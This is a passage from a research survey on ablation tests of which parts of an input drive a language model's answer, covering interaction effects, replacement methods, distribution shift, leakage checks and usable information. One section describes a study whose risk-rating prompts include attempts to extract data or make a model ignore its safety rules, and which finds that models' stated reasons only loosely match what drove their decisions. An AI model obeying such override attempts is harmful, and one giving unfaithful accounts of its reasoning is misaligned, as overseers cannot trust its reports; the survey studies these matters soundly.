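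To work out what a model would have written if something had been different, Ravfogel and colleagues specify how each token is sampled. Their software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. Holding the random numbers constant fully determines the output, so a researcher can change something else and see the result. They defend this method as simple and well established, but acknowledge that other methods would fit the same probabilities. A count of necessary pieces of context that depends on this method therefore partly reflects the choice of sampling method.

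Sharing random numbers is useful even when only the difference in success rates matters. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared different models on the same questions and found that sharing random numbers cut the number of samples needed by up to 75%. It changed which outputs were compared with each other, but not any model's success rate. The same reasoning applies to one model with two inputs, although the reduction would depend on how similarly the model behaves on them.

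Researchers often avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable token, though small numerical differences can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) ran 500 questions 50 times each on three older models from OpenAI and Google at temperature 0. Depending on the model and the dataset, 1% to 7% of outputs differed in wording from the most common one, but at most 3% differed in meaning. This variation is small enough to ignore when measuring a large effect, but for a small effect it makes sense to run each unchanged input twice and see how often the output changes anyway.

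### Two pieces at once

Most inputs contain several pieces relevant to the answer, and the effect of removing one depends on which others are present. The simplest cases follow logical rules. Under OR, either piece is enough, as when Ana says that the glasses are in the blue crate and later that the blue crate is full of glasses. Under AND, the model needs both pieces, as when she says that the glasses came from her aunt and, separately, that her aunt's crate is the blue one.

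XOR, or "exclusive or", covers pieces of context that cancel each other. Suppose the label on a crate faces the room. Ana asks the robot to turn the crate around, and later asks it to do so again. The model has to output which way the label faces at the end.

| Rule | Both pieces | First piece alone | Second piece alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Blue crate | Blue crate | Blue crate | Guess |
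| AND | Blue crate | Guess | Guess | Guess |
| XOR | Faces the room | Faces the wall | Faces the wall | Faces the room |

A piece is sufficient here if supplying it alone gives the same output as supplying both, and necessary if withholding it changes that output. Each remark is sufficient but not necessary under OR, and necessary but not sufficient under AND. Each of the two requests to turn the crate is also necessary but not sufficient, though withholding both gives the same output as supplying both.

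Withholding one remark at a time makes both remarks in the OR case look irrelevant, because either one is enough for the prediction. Supplying one at a time makes both remarks in the AND case look irrelevant, because the prediction needs them together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the same problem in experiments on a model's internal parts. Disrupting one part at a time reveals parts that work together under AND, and restoring one part at a time reveals parts that can substitute for each other under OR.

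Running all four conditions avoids the trap and gives a simple measure of how the pieces interact:

interaction = score(both) − score(first alone) − score(second alone) + score(neither)

If a right answer scores 1 and a guess among four crates scores 0.25 on average, the interaction is −0.75 under OR and +0.75 under AND. A negative value indicates that the pieces carry overlapping information, and a positive value that the model needs them together. Each added piece doubles the number of combinations. Twenty remarks have more than a million, so researchers usually test only a few.

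*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines necessity more strictly. A piece is necessary only if withholding it reduces the prediction to roughly what the model produces with no information. If a model scores 0.70 with the full input, 0.50 without the piece and 0.20 with no information, the piece is useful but not strictly necessary, because the rest of the input still adds 0.30.

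Under this definition, a necessary piece and a sufficient piece must usually overlap. If they didn't, withholding the necessary piece would leave the whole sufficient piece in the input. The prediction should then be close to the full-context one, because the sufficient piece is there, and also close to the no-information one, because the necessary piece is missing. It can't be both if those two predictions are far apart. The argument fails if other text can stop a sufficient piece from having its effect, so the theorem assumes either that adding text to a sufficient piece leaves it sufficient or that adding text to a necessary piece leaves it necessary.

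Even with all four conditions, the results don't show which of two redundant pieces the model used. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. It would still reject her if she were a man, because of her credit score, or if her credit were good, because she is a woman. Changing either fact alone makes no difference, so neither counts as necessary.

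Most people would say that the bank rejected Alice because she is a woman, since it never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues reach this conclusion by changing her gender while holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. They criticise Pearl's three probabilities for ignoring such intermediate facts. Input ablation has the same limitation, because the researcher changes the input and sees only the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related point about experiments inside models. To show that a part was necessary for a particular output, a researcher has to specify what stays fixed when that part is removed.

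### When neither half reveals the answer

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which two pieces of the input predict the label perfectly together but are useless separately. They used natural language inference data, where each premise-hypothesis pair is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that the two code words together determined the label.

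| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A model given only the A in the premise or only the B in the hypothesis therefore still has three equally likely labels to choose from, while a model given both can look up the answer. This extends XOR to three labels. In the purest version, these nine pairs of code words are the entire dataset, so accuracy can't exceed one in three with half the input but can reach 100% with both halves.

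Testing inputs one at a time reveals less about an XOR than about an AND. If a robot may enter a room only when the door is open and the floor is dry, knowing that the door is shut is enough to conclude that it may not enter. With the code words, knowing only one half doesn't make any label more likely, so a supply test on each half would make both look useless.

The result follows from the design of the table, so it shows only that such patterns are possible. Feng and colleagues provide evidence from real data. Their model trained on the hypothesis alone reached 70.10% accuracy, and another trained on the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise reached 74.6%. A model with the full input reached 88.28%. The extra noun often looks irrelevant. Given "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", the model correctly predicted a contradiction, probably because people near a camera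 in the training data tend to be smiling.

The gain of 4.5 percentage points is modest, but it amounts to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. A low score on one part of the input is therefore weak evidence that the part is irrelevant, since it may be useful when other parts of the input are present.

### How small a sufficient piece should be

The full context is always sufficient for a deterministic model's prediction, so sufficiency is only informative if the piece is small. Lin and colleagues look for a subset of a document's sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer to the same question. Journalists working with police records, for example, want to check an answer without rereading 35 pages.

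They call such a subset minimal if deleting any one of its sentences changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller part of it gives the same answer. With both requests to turn the crate, the model outputs "faces the room". Deleting either request changes the output, so the pair is minimal. But deleting both restores it, so the pair isn't strictly minimal. A search that removes one sentence at a time would stop at the pair, even though the model needs neither request.

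The two definitions coincide if the remaining sentences can be added to any sufficient subset one at a time, in some order, without losing the answer at any step. To test how robust sufficiency is, Lin and colleagues took minimal subsets and added random sentences from the same document. The answer stayed the same in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, so the added sentences changed it rarely but often enough to matter.

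Watson and colleagues report an example of such an exception. A model rated the stripped-down film review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. The word "even" alone was sufficient for this rating, but replacing "choose" while keeping "even" flipped the rating to positive.

A document may also contain several minimal subsets. If a police file names the same officer in three places, each mention may be sufficient by itself. Finding one therefore doesn't show that the model relied on it or that the rest of the file is irrelevant. And a subset may be sufficient for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that must average the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone produces the right answer, but it would be odd to call it the basis for the average.

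Watson and colleagues count a piece as sufficient if it produces the answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9. They look for the smallest or otherwise most preferred of these pieces, then calculate what share of the cases with that answer contain at least one of them. A higher threshold yields more reliable pieces but leaves more cases unexplained.

Text that stays in the input in every condition also affects the result. Ana's remark can be sufficient for "move blue top" only together with her instruction to put the glasses on the top shelf. In the Minecraft study, the worldstate was always present and could substitute for some of the earlier dialogue. The more information the researcher always keeps, the more easily any piece looks sufficient. If the kept text alone determines the answer, every piece passes the sufficiency test. Researchers can detect this with the "neither"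 condition, which contains only the text that is always kept.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

Searching for a minimal subset can require many runs. Prompting the model to identify the sentences it relied on would be more convenient. Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on five datasets, and the identified sentences reproduced the model's answer 65% to 79% of the time.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) score models' explanations of their decisions separately for necessity and sufficiency. They tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 with four different amounts of reasoning, each counted as a separate model. Each model performed two tasks on invented data and ranked the three factors it said most influenced each decision.

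One task was to recommend one of 13 financial advisors to each of 100 clients, based on 18 fields such as age, income and financial goals. The other was to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to extract data or to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules.

For a factor f, an original input x and the model's original decision M(x), the scores are

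necessity(f) = share of trials in which M(x with f changed) ≠ M(x)

sufficiency(f) = share of trials in which M(x with f kept and the other factors removed) = M(x)

Pawar and colleagues ran each changed input three times at temperature 0. They kept the advisor pool in every input, along with the ordinary request in the risk task, and they describe sufficiency as relative to this fixed context. The scores measure whether the model's decision changes, not whether it is correct. In the risk task, even a one-point difference counts as a change.

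| Result | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between necessity and sufficiency rankings, by model | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Average correlation between the model's stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Average correlation between the model's stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
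| An uncited factor beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the advisor task, knowing which of the three cited factors was most necessary reveals little about which was most sufficient. Redundancy and interaction would produce this pattern. For example, if a client's income and net worth both point to the same advisor, either may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

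The scoring method may also contribute. Each ranking contains only three factors, and with three valid trials each score can take only four values, so ties are common and one changed decision can reorder the ranking. In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues tested necessity by replacing a field with a very different value, but tested sufficiency by marking the other fields as unknown. In the risk task, they deleted passages for both scores. Using the same kind of ablation for both scores could explain part of the higher agreement in the risk task.

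The sufficiency score also doesn't account for a model's default answer. If a model recommended the same advisor to a client whose fields were all unknown, every field could look sufficient. Subtracting the result with every field removed would correct for this, as in the "no attack" case from the Wikipedia comments.

The figures for uncited factors can also mislead. In the advisor task, they compare the highest-scoring of 15 uncited fields with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, so an uncited field would often score higher by chance alone. In a fairer comparison, the three cited fields averaged 0.584 for necessity and 0.264 for sufficiency, while the three highest-scoring uncited fields averaged 0.561 and 0.261. The cited fields were about as influential as these uncited ones, even though the uncited ones were chosen for their high scores. The explanations are informative, but they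 can't replace the tests.

More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5.4 choose its factors. The share of responses that omitted a more sufficient factor fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting in the advisor task, and from 25% to 3% in the risk task. The order of the cited factors did not improve as steadily. Its correlation with necessity in the advisor task rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium reasoning, then dropped to 0.353 at high.

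Pawar and colleagues also checked how much the necessity scores depend on how the input is changed. On Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, they compared replacing a client's field with a very different value against marking it as unknown. Replacement gave average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the factors the models had ranked first, second and third. Marking the field as unknown lowered all three scores, to 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254, but kept their order.

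Pawar and colleagues then tried replacements close to the original. In the risk task, swapping the top-ranked passage for one from a contrasting risk category changed the rating in 70.6% of trials. Swapping it for another passage from the same category still changed the rating in 31.1%. Either the ratings depend heavily on exact wording or they vary between runs. The two explanations are hard to separate because the paper doesn't report how often the rating changes when an unchanged prompt is run again.

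## What takes the place of withheld text

Pawar and colleagues measured lower necessity when they marked a client's field as unknown than when they replaced it with a very different value. The models and clients were the same, so the difference came from the replacement. Any researcher who withholds a passage from a fixed model at test time has to choose what the model receives instead, and the replacement can itself change the prediction.

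### Five replacements

Suppose a researcher wants to withhold Ana's remark that the glasses are in the blue crate.

| Replacement | Text in place of the remark |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Placeholder | "[remark removed]" or "The glasses are in the ___ crate" |
| Contrasting value | "The glasses are in the green crate" |
| Text from another example | "The piano goes by the window" |
| Shuffled order | "crate the are blue glasses in the" |

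Deletion is the simplest method and still a common one. Li and colleagues write the effect of deleting a part x̃ from an input x as

effect = d(M(x), M(x without x̃))

where M(x) is the model's output and d is any measure of how much two outputs differ. Deleting Ana's whole remark removes everything it contained and leaves a normal conversation. But the conversation is shorter, the later remarks move closer to the start, and words that referred back to the remark lose their meaning. If Ana's next sentence was "It's the heavy one", "it" may now seem to refer to the delivery. Deleting single words does more damage. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a film review, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", that shrinks to "gorgeous seductive".

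A placeholder can keep the length and position of the original, but it shows the model that something is missing. A model that reads "[remark removed]" may ask Ana which crate she meant when it would otherwise have guessed, and a scoring program would count the question as a failure. A gap inside the sentence also leaves some information, here that the glasses are in one particular crate. Even blank space can change a model's predictions. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The model's accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% when neutral text padded the input to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space padded it to the same length.

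A contrasting value preserves grammar, length and position, and leaves no obvious gap, but it also gives the model false information. Suppose a model always picks the right crate out of four when it has the original remark. If the researcher deletes the remark, the model guesses and is right 25% of the time, so accuracy falls by 75 points. If the remark falsely names the green crate instead, a model that follows it is never right, so accuracy falls by 100 points. The extra 25 points come from misleading the model. A contrasting value is therefore a good test of whether the model follows the remark, but it overstates what the model loses without the remark.

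Text from another customer's conversation reads naturally and can match the remark in length. It removes the original information unless it happens to contain the same information, which is quite likely if it is about glasses and the company packs most glasses in blue. It can also add information of its own. A line about a piano is probably harmless, but "the glasses are in the red crate" amounts to a contrasting value.

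Shuffling removes only the order. A model could still guess the blue crate from Ana's scrambled words, so shuffling is a poor way to withhold a remark. It makes more sense when the order is the context being tested. In a Minecraft log, for example, placing a block and then removing it leaves the cell empty, while the same two moves in the opposite order leave it full.

### Scores for removing and keeping

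The two scores from DeYoung and colleagues both depend on the replacement. Let p(x) be the probability that the model assigns, on input x, to the answer it chose on the full input. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input with the piece replaced)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(input with everything but the piece replaced)

Suppose the model gives "move blue top" a probability of 0.90 on the full conversation, 0.30 without the remark, and 0.85 with only the remark and the final instruction. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the piece is sufficient. Both scores can be negative, and both use the probability of the answer the model chose, whether or not it was correct.

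Some researchers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do this for models that cite sentences from a document in support of each statement they write. They delete sentences and compare logarithms of probabilities:

necessity = log p(statement | full context) − log p(statement | context without the cited sentences)

sufficiency = log p(statement | cited sentences alone) − log p(statement | full context)

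Adding the two scores cancels the full-context term. The total compares only the two ablated runs, so it depends entirely on how the model handles inputs with text missing. Even so, using the total both to train a model and to choose among candidate citations raised citation quality, as judged by GPT-4o, from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of long documents.

### Unfamiliar inputs

In any fixed-model ablation, a drop in the score may come from distribution shift, as with the short input in the Minecraft study. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete earlier version of this objection, which is that it is hard to tell whether a drop comes from the shift or from the lost information.

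Hase and colleagues thought this objection too weak. For a single trained model, they argue, the drop was clearly caused by the researcher replacing some words. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model with different training. Their own objection is that people expect such a test to show what the model learned from data, but its result on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance.

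They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token. Every ablated input is then the same token, which never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on the random numbers and settings at the start of training. If the model happens to rate the token 90% positive, removing "wonderful" will seem to matter little and removing "awful" a great deal. Another random start could reverse the result.

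How serious this is depends on the claim. If a company wants to know whether its robot will behave differently when customers leave out a remark, the drop is valid evidence whatever its cause. But a claim that the model uses the information in the remark requires ruling out the strangeness of the input as the cause of the drop.

Hase and colleagues compared five replacements on two language models of the time, BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base. They trained ten copies of each on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and ten on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens by

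- replacing them with the mask token
- setting an attention mask, which stops the model from reading them but keeps their positions
- deleting them
- setting the numbers that represent them to zero
- averaging the model's predictions over fill-ins from a language model.

Since each method removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were. The mask token and the attention mask did best. Deletion was up to 4.72 percentage points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2, and zeros were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the same data. The fill-ins were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

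Besides unfamiliarity, the information that each method leaves or adds may explain some of the differences. Mask tokens, unlike deletion, show how many words are missing and where, and a fill-in can contain words that point to the wrong label.

To remedy this, they also trained on ablated inputs, adding a copy of each training example with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacements.

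The necessity and sufficiency results changed too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a random search for the most important words found a set whose removal lowered the standard model's confidence by 55.8 points. For the model trained with ablated inputs, the same search lowered confidence by 31.6 points. On SNLI, the search found small sets of words that kept the standard model's confidence intact, but with the best sets it found for the other model, confidence fell by 15.4 points. So some of the original results probably came from unfamiliar inputs. The extra training may also have changed which words the model relies on, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Training a separate model only on the reduced input also avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it too tests a different model from the original.

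### Newer models and milder replacements

Deleting one whole remark from a conversation probably causes little distribution shift for a current chat model, because the model has processed a huge variety of text and the shortened conversation resembles any other. Heavier ablation still causes distribution shift. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of words that a model's attention weighted most heavily and compared them with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the chosen words beat at preserving the prediction.

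| Model and data | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with words from other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, short inference pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, short inference pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on short pairs, the chosen words look much more important than random ones when the withheld text is deleted, but slightly less important than random ones when borrowed words fill the gaps. On long reviews this difference reverses, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly broken text, while borrowed words preserve its length. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the replacement moved the result across Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence.

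They also found that placeholders work badly on GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, wasn't trained to fill in gaps. On short film reviews, the win rate was 59.8% with deletion but only about 13% with either of two placeholder tokens. The 2021 advice to use a mask token therefore doesn't apply to models like GPT-2.

Another option is to remove words only partially. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) adds "soft" versions of both scores, computed by hiding part of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's importance. This avoids gaps in the text, but it requires access to the model's internals, and a partly hidden word may also be unfamiliar to the model.

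Some researchers doubt that removal tests suit large language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may ignore its input and answer from memory, or refuse to answer when the ablated text looks unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still counts baselines unfamiliar to the model as a basic flaw of methods that alter the input. These objections are good reasons to record refusals separately and include the "neither" condition, but they are weaker when the researcher removes a whole remark and the remaining conversation still reads naturally.

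### When removing text raises the score

Text that contains no evidence about an answer can still affect the model's prediction. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) place different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measure the change in the raw score from which the model computes a probability for "Berlin".

| Text placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
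|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, a sentence about computers hurts the prediction almost as much as a false statement about the capital. The sentence about France helps, though it contains nothing about Germany, because it shows the pattern of the answer. Deleting it would lower the score for "Berlin", so a withholding test could wrongly suggest that it provides information about Germany.

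A change in the raw score doesn't always change the answer, but with enough irrelevant text the answers change too. Kukreja and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from HotpotQA, each with the two passages needed to answer it, and added other Wikipedia paragraphs. Accuracy was 0.68 with no extra paragraphs, 0.70 with two, 0.44 with four and 0.18 with eight. Irrelevant text occasionally raised accuracy, as it did for Pythia-6.9B, which went from 0.62 to 0.66 on medical questions when they added one irrelevant abstract.

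If the input with eight extra paragraphs is the full-context baseline, a supply test of the two useful passages raises accuracy from 0.18 to 0.68. The passages are clearly sufficient to match the baseline, but the increase comes from removing distractions. If a passage's useful information raises accuracy by ten points and its distraction lowers accuracy by ten, a withholding test shows no change and the passage looks unnecessary. In the Minecraft study, cutting long arcs down to the short input may have removed some distraction along with useful dialogue, so the drop of 0.038 could understate how useful that dialogue was.

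This affects larger models as well. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, a leading model of 2025, on 11 datasets. Its average score was 77.8 with clean inputs, 70.8 with an unrelated document added and 62.5 with an unrelated chat history added.

The length of an input may affect a model's performance separately from its content. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended 1,000 MMLU problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of the problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when an attention mask hid all the added tokens, so the researchers concluded that length alone does harm. If so, deleting any passage could help a model just by shortening its input.

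Liu found a similar loss with masked text on MMLU but disputes the explanation. In a separate task, a model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 with neutral filler in view, but 0.48 to 0.54 when an attention mask hid the same filler. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap in positions, which the model never encountered in training. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to 0.11 to 0.21 at 8,000 tokens or more.

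These results come from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, so length may still matter for reasoning. But they show that an attention mask, one of the best replacements for words in short sentences, can be a bad way to hide a long passage. They also help explain why irrelevant text was so harmful on HotpotQA, where the extra paragraphs probably resemble the evidence more than Liu's neutral filler does.

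### Checking whether the information is gone

A score may stay the same after ablation only because the remaining text repeats the withheld information. In a leakage check, the researcher tests for this by trying to recover that information from what is left. For Ana's conversation, the researcher would give the ablated text to a person or a strong model and ask which crate contains the glasses. The reader could answer from Ana's later comment that the blue crate is full of glasses. If the reader is right 90% of the time instead of 25%, the ablation has failed to withhold the information, and an unchanged score is no evidence that the model can do without it.

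Replacement text can also reveal the label. When Basu and Chakraborty filled gaps with words from other examples, they blocked words that would give the label away, then searched for any they had missed. They estimated that fewer than 0.2% of examples would receive such a word. A broader check found possible leaks in 3.7% of 490 examples, with no statistically significant effect on the win rate.

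Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found the same failure in removals inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a fact, such as whether a string of binary digits has contained an odd number of ones so far, from the numbers a model computes. Researchers often delete the direction the probe uses, which is one weighted combination of those numbers, and use the change in the model's accuracy to test whether the model needs the fact. But when Jiang trained a new probe after the deletion, it read the fact about as well as the original probe had. In one model, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988.

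Suppose a model stores an answer y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if the rest of the model uses the first copy, even though y is still there. Accuracy doesn't change if the rest of the model uses the second copy, so neither result shows whether the model needs y.

Jiang then deleted directions one at a time until new probes did no better than chance, or until 100 had been deleted. On two tasks, deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the models' above-chance accuracy, but this procedure removed 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%. In one run, a new probe scored 0.514, against 0.5 for chance, and the model still solved the task. This is much better evidence that the model can solve the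 task without the fact in that part of its computation, because the new probe had failed to find it there.

Even so, Jiang's probes detect only information stored in a simple linear form, so a copy stored in a more complex form could survive. Likewise, the tested model might recover withheld information from the text even if a weak reader can't. It also may not have used information that a reader does recover.

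Checking the text for leakage also misses what the model retains from training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing the relevant sentences had limited effect on generated biographies, because models can write plausible text from memory.

### Controls for the replacement

The most direct control is to remove an irrelevant passage of equal length from a similar position. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on full conversations, 50% without the remark about the crate, and 75% without an equally long remark about the late delivery. Removing text of that length lowers accuracy by about 5 points, so about 25 of the 30 points lost without the crate remark are due to its content. This subtraction is approximate, since the two deletions may disrupt the conversation to different degrees. Removing several irrelevant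 passages in turn would show how much this drop varies.

Without this control, a large drop can be meaningless. In one test, *ICE* removed the supposedly important steps from a model's written reasoning (Basu and Chakraborty). For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, removing almost anything damaged the answer. The supposedly important steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which on its own would suggest they were essential, but they scored higher than only 19% of random selections of the same size.

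When researchers replace text instead of deleting it, Liu recommends a comparison with neutral, readable text in the same positions. Repeating the test with methods that have different side effects is also useful. Deletion shortens the input, whereas borrowed text preserves the length but adds content. If both lower the score by a similar amount, neither side effect is a likely explanation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeats its test in this way. It first sets words' representations to zero to compare methods for finding influential words, then repeats the full comparison with a padding token that preserves length. The proposed method remained best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

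The same approach could help explain the Minecraft result, where part of the drop may come from short inputs that begin mid-negotiation. Starting these inputs with a neutral instruction such as "carry on with the build" would give them a familiar opening without restoring the missing dialogue. If the score then rose from 0.311 towards 0.349, the unfamiliar opening would account for some of the drop.

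## Training a new model on the reduced input

Retrained ablation avoids unfamiliar inputs because each model is tested only on the kind of input it was trained on. To find out whether its robots need customers' remarks about crates, the removal company could train one model on complete conversations and another on conversations without those remarks, then test each on the same kind of conversation it was trained on.

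The drawback is that the result no longer describes the original model. Suppose the robot's model picks the right crate 90% of the time, but only 40% when the company deletes the remarks at test time. A new model trained without the remarks might reach 80% by learning to use later warnings about fragile crates that the original model ignored. The original model depends heavily on the remarks, even though the conversations contain a good substitute for them. The 80% measures what a model can learn from the conversations without the remarks, so a company that wants to know how its existing robot will behave without them needs the 40%.

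Chaturvedi and colleagues' sufficiency scores of 0.380 and 0.392 likewise compare what two copies of Llama-3-8B learned from different inputs, so they can't show which parts of the history were used by the model trained on all of it.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines the quantity that a retrained ablation estimates. The paper starts from a problem with Claude Shannon's measure of information. By that measure, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though a real reader without the key learns nothing from it.

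Their definition therefore names the readers. Let V be a class of models, such as every model that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B could produce, and let p(y | x) be the probability a model gives to the correct answer y on input x. Then

H(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ p(y | x) that any model in V achieves

usable information from X to Y = H(Y | no input) − H(Y | X)

Suppose the glasses are equally likely to be in any of four crates. With no input, the best possible model gives each crate a probability of 0.25, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty. If the best model in V gives the right crate a probability of 0.5 whenever it has Ana's remark, 1 bit remains, so the remark contains 1 bit of usable information. Encrypting the remark with a strong cipher would leave its Shannon information unchanged but reduce its usable information to nearly zero.

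Decrypting the remark would restore the usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no computation on an input can add information about the answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about the numbers inside a model, which may contain an answer in a form that a simple predictor can't extract.

A retrained supply test estimates the usable information in the piece alone. A retrained withholding test estimates what the piece X adds to the rest of the context B:

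H(Y | B) − H(Y | B and X)

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on several versions of SNLI, a dataset of premise-hypothesis pairs. They measured how many bits of information each version provided about the correct label, compared with a model fine-tuned on empty inputs. With three equally common labels, the maximum is about 1.58 bits.

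| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Hypothesis alone | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Premise alone | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The premise alone does not help predict the label, since the same premise often appears with several hypotheses that have different labels. But adding it to the hypothesis contributes another 0.5 to 0.7 bits, roughly half the total. The premise would therefore seem useless in a supply test but very important in a withholding test. Word order contributes less than 0.1 bits, which is odd for a task that is supposed to test whether one sentence follows from another.

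Usable information also depends on the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" could come from a restaurant review or a film review, and that the amount of usable information it contains about the reviewer's opinion could differ between collections of restaurant and film reviews, even for the same class of models.

This definition refers to the best model in V, but an experiment has to use the model that training finds from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, which are looser for smaller samples and more flexible classes of models. Estimates of usable information are sometimes negative, although by definition the true value can't be, because a model can ignore an input that doesn't help.

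### When deleting words improves the predictions

The 2018 study *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* had altered the context of a trained language model at test time. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, objected that such tests mix up lost information with unfamiliar input, and repeated the exercise with retraining. They trained small language models from scratch on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. Each model received 512 tokens of earlier text, altered in one particular way, followed by ordinary recent text. The score for an alteration is

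share of information removed = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) ÷ (loss without the earlier text − loss with intact text)

where the loss is the average of −log p for the next token. A share of 0% means that the alteration did no harm, and 100% means that the altered text was as useless as no text.

Deleting everything except the nouns from the longer context removed only 20% of the information it provided for predicting the next 256 tokens. Keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. Shuffling all the words removed 41%, but shuffling them only within groups of three removed 14%, even though this can turn "dog bites man" into "man bites dog". These are shares of a small total, since the longer context reduced the models' perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word) by only about 4%.

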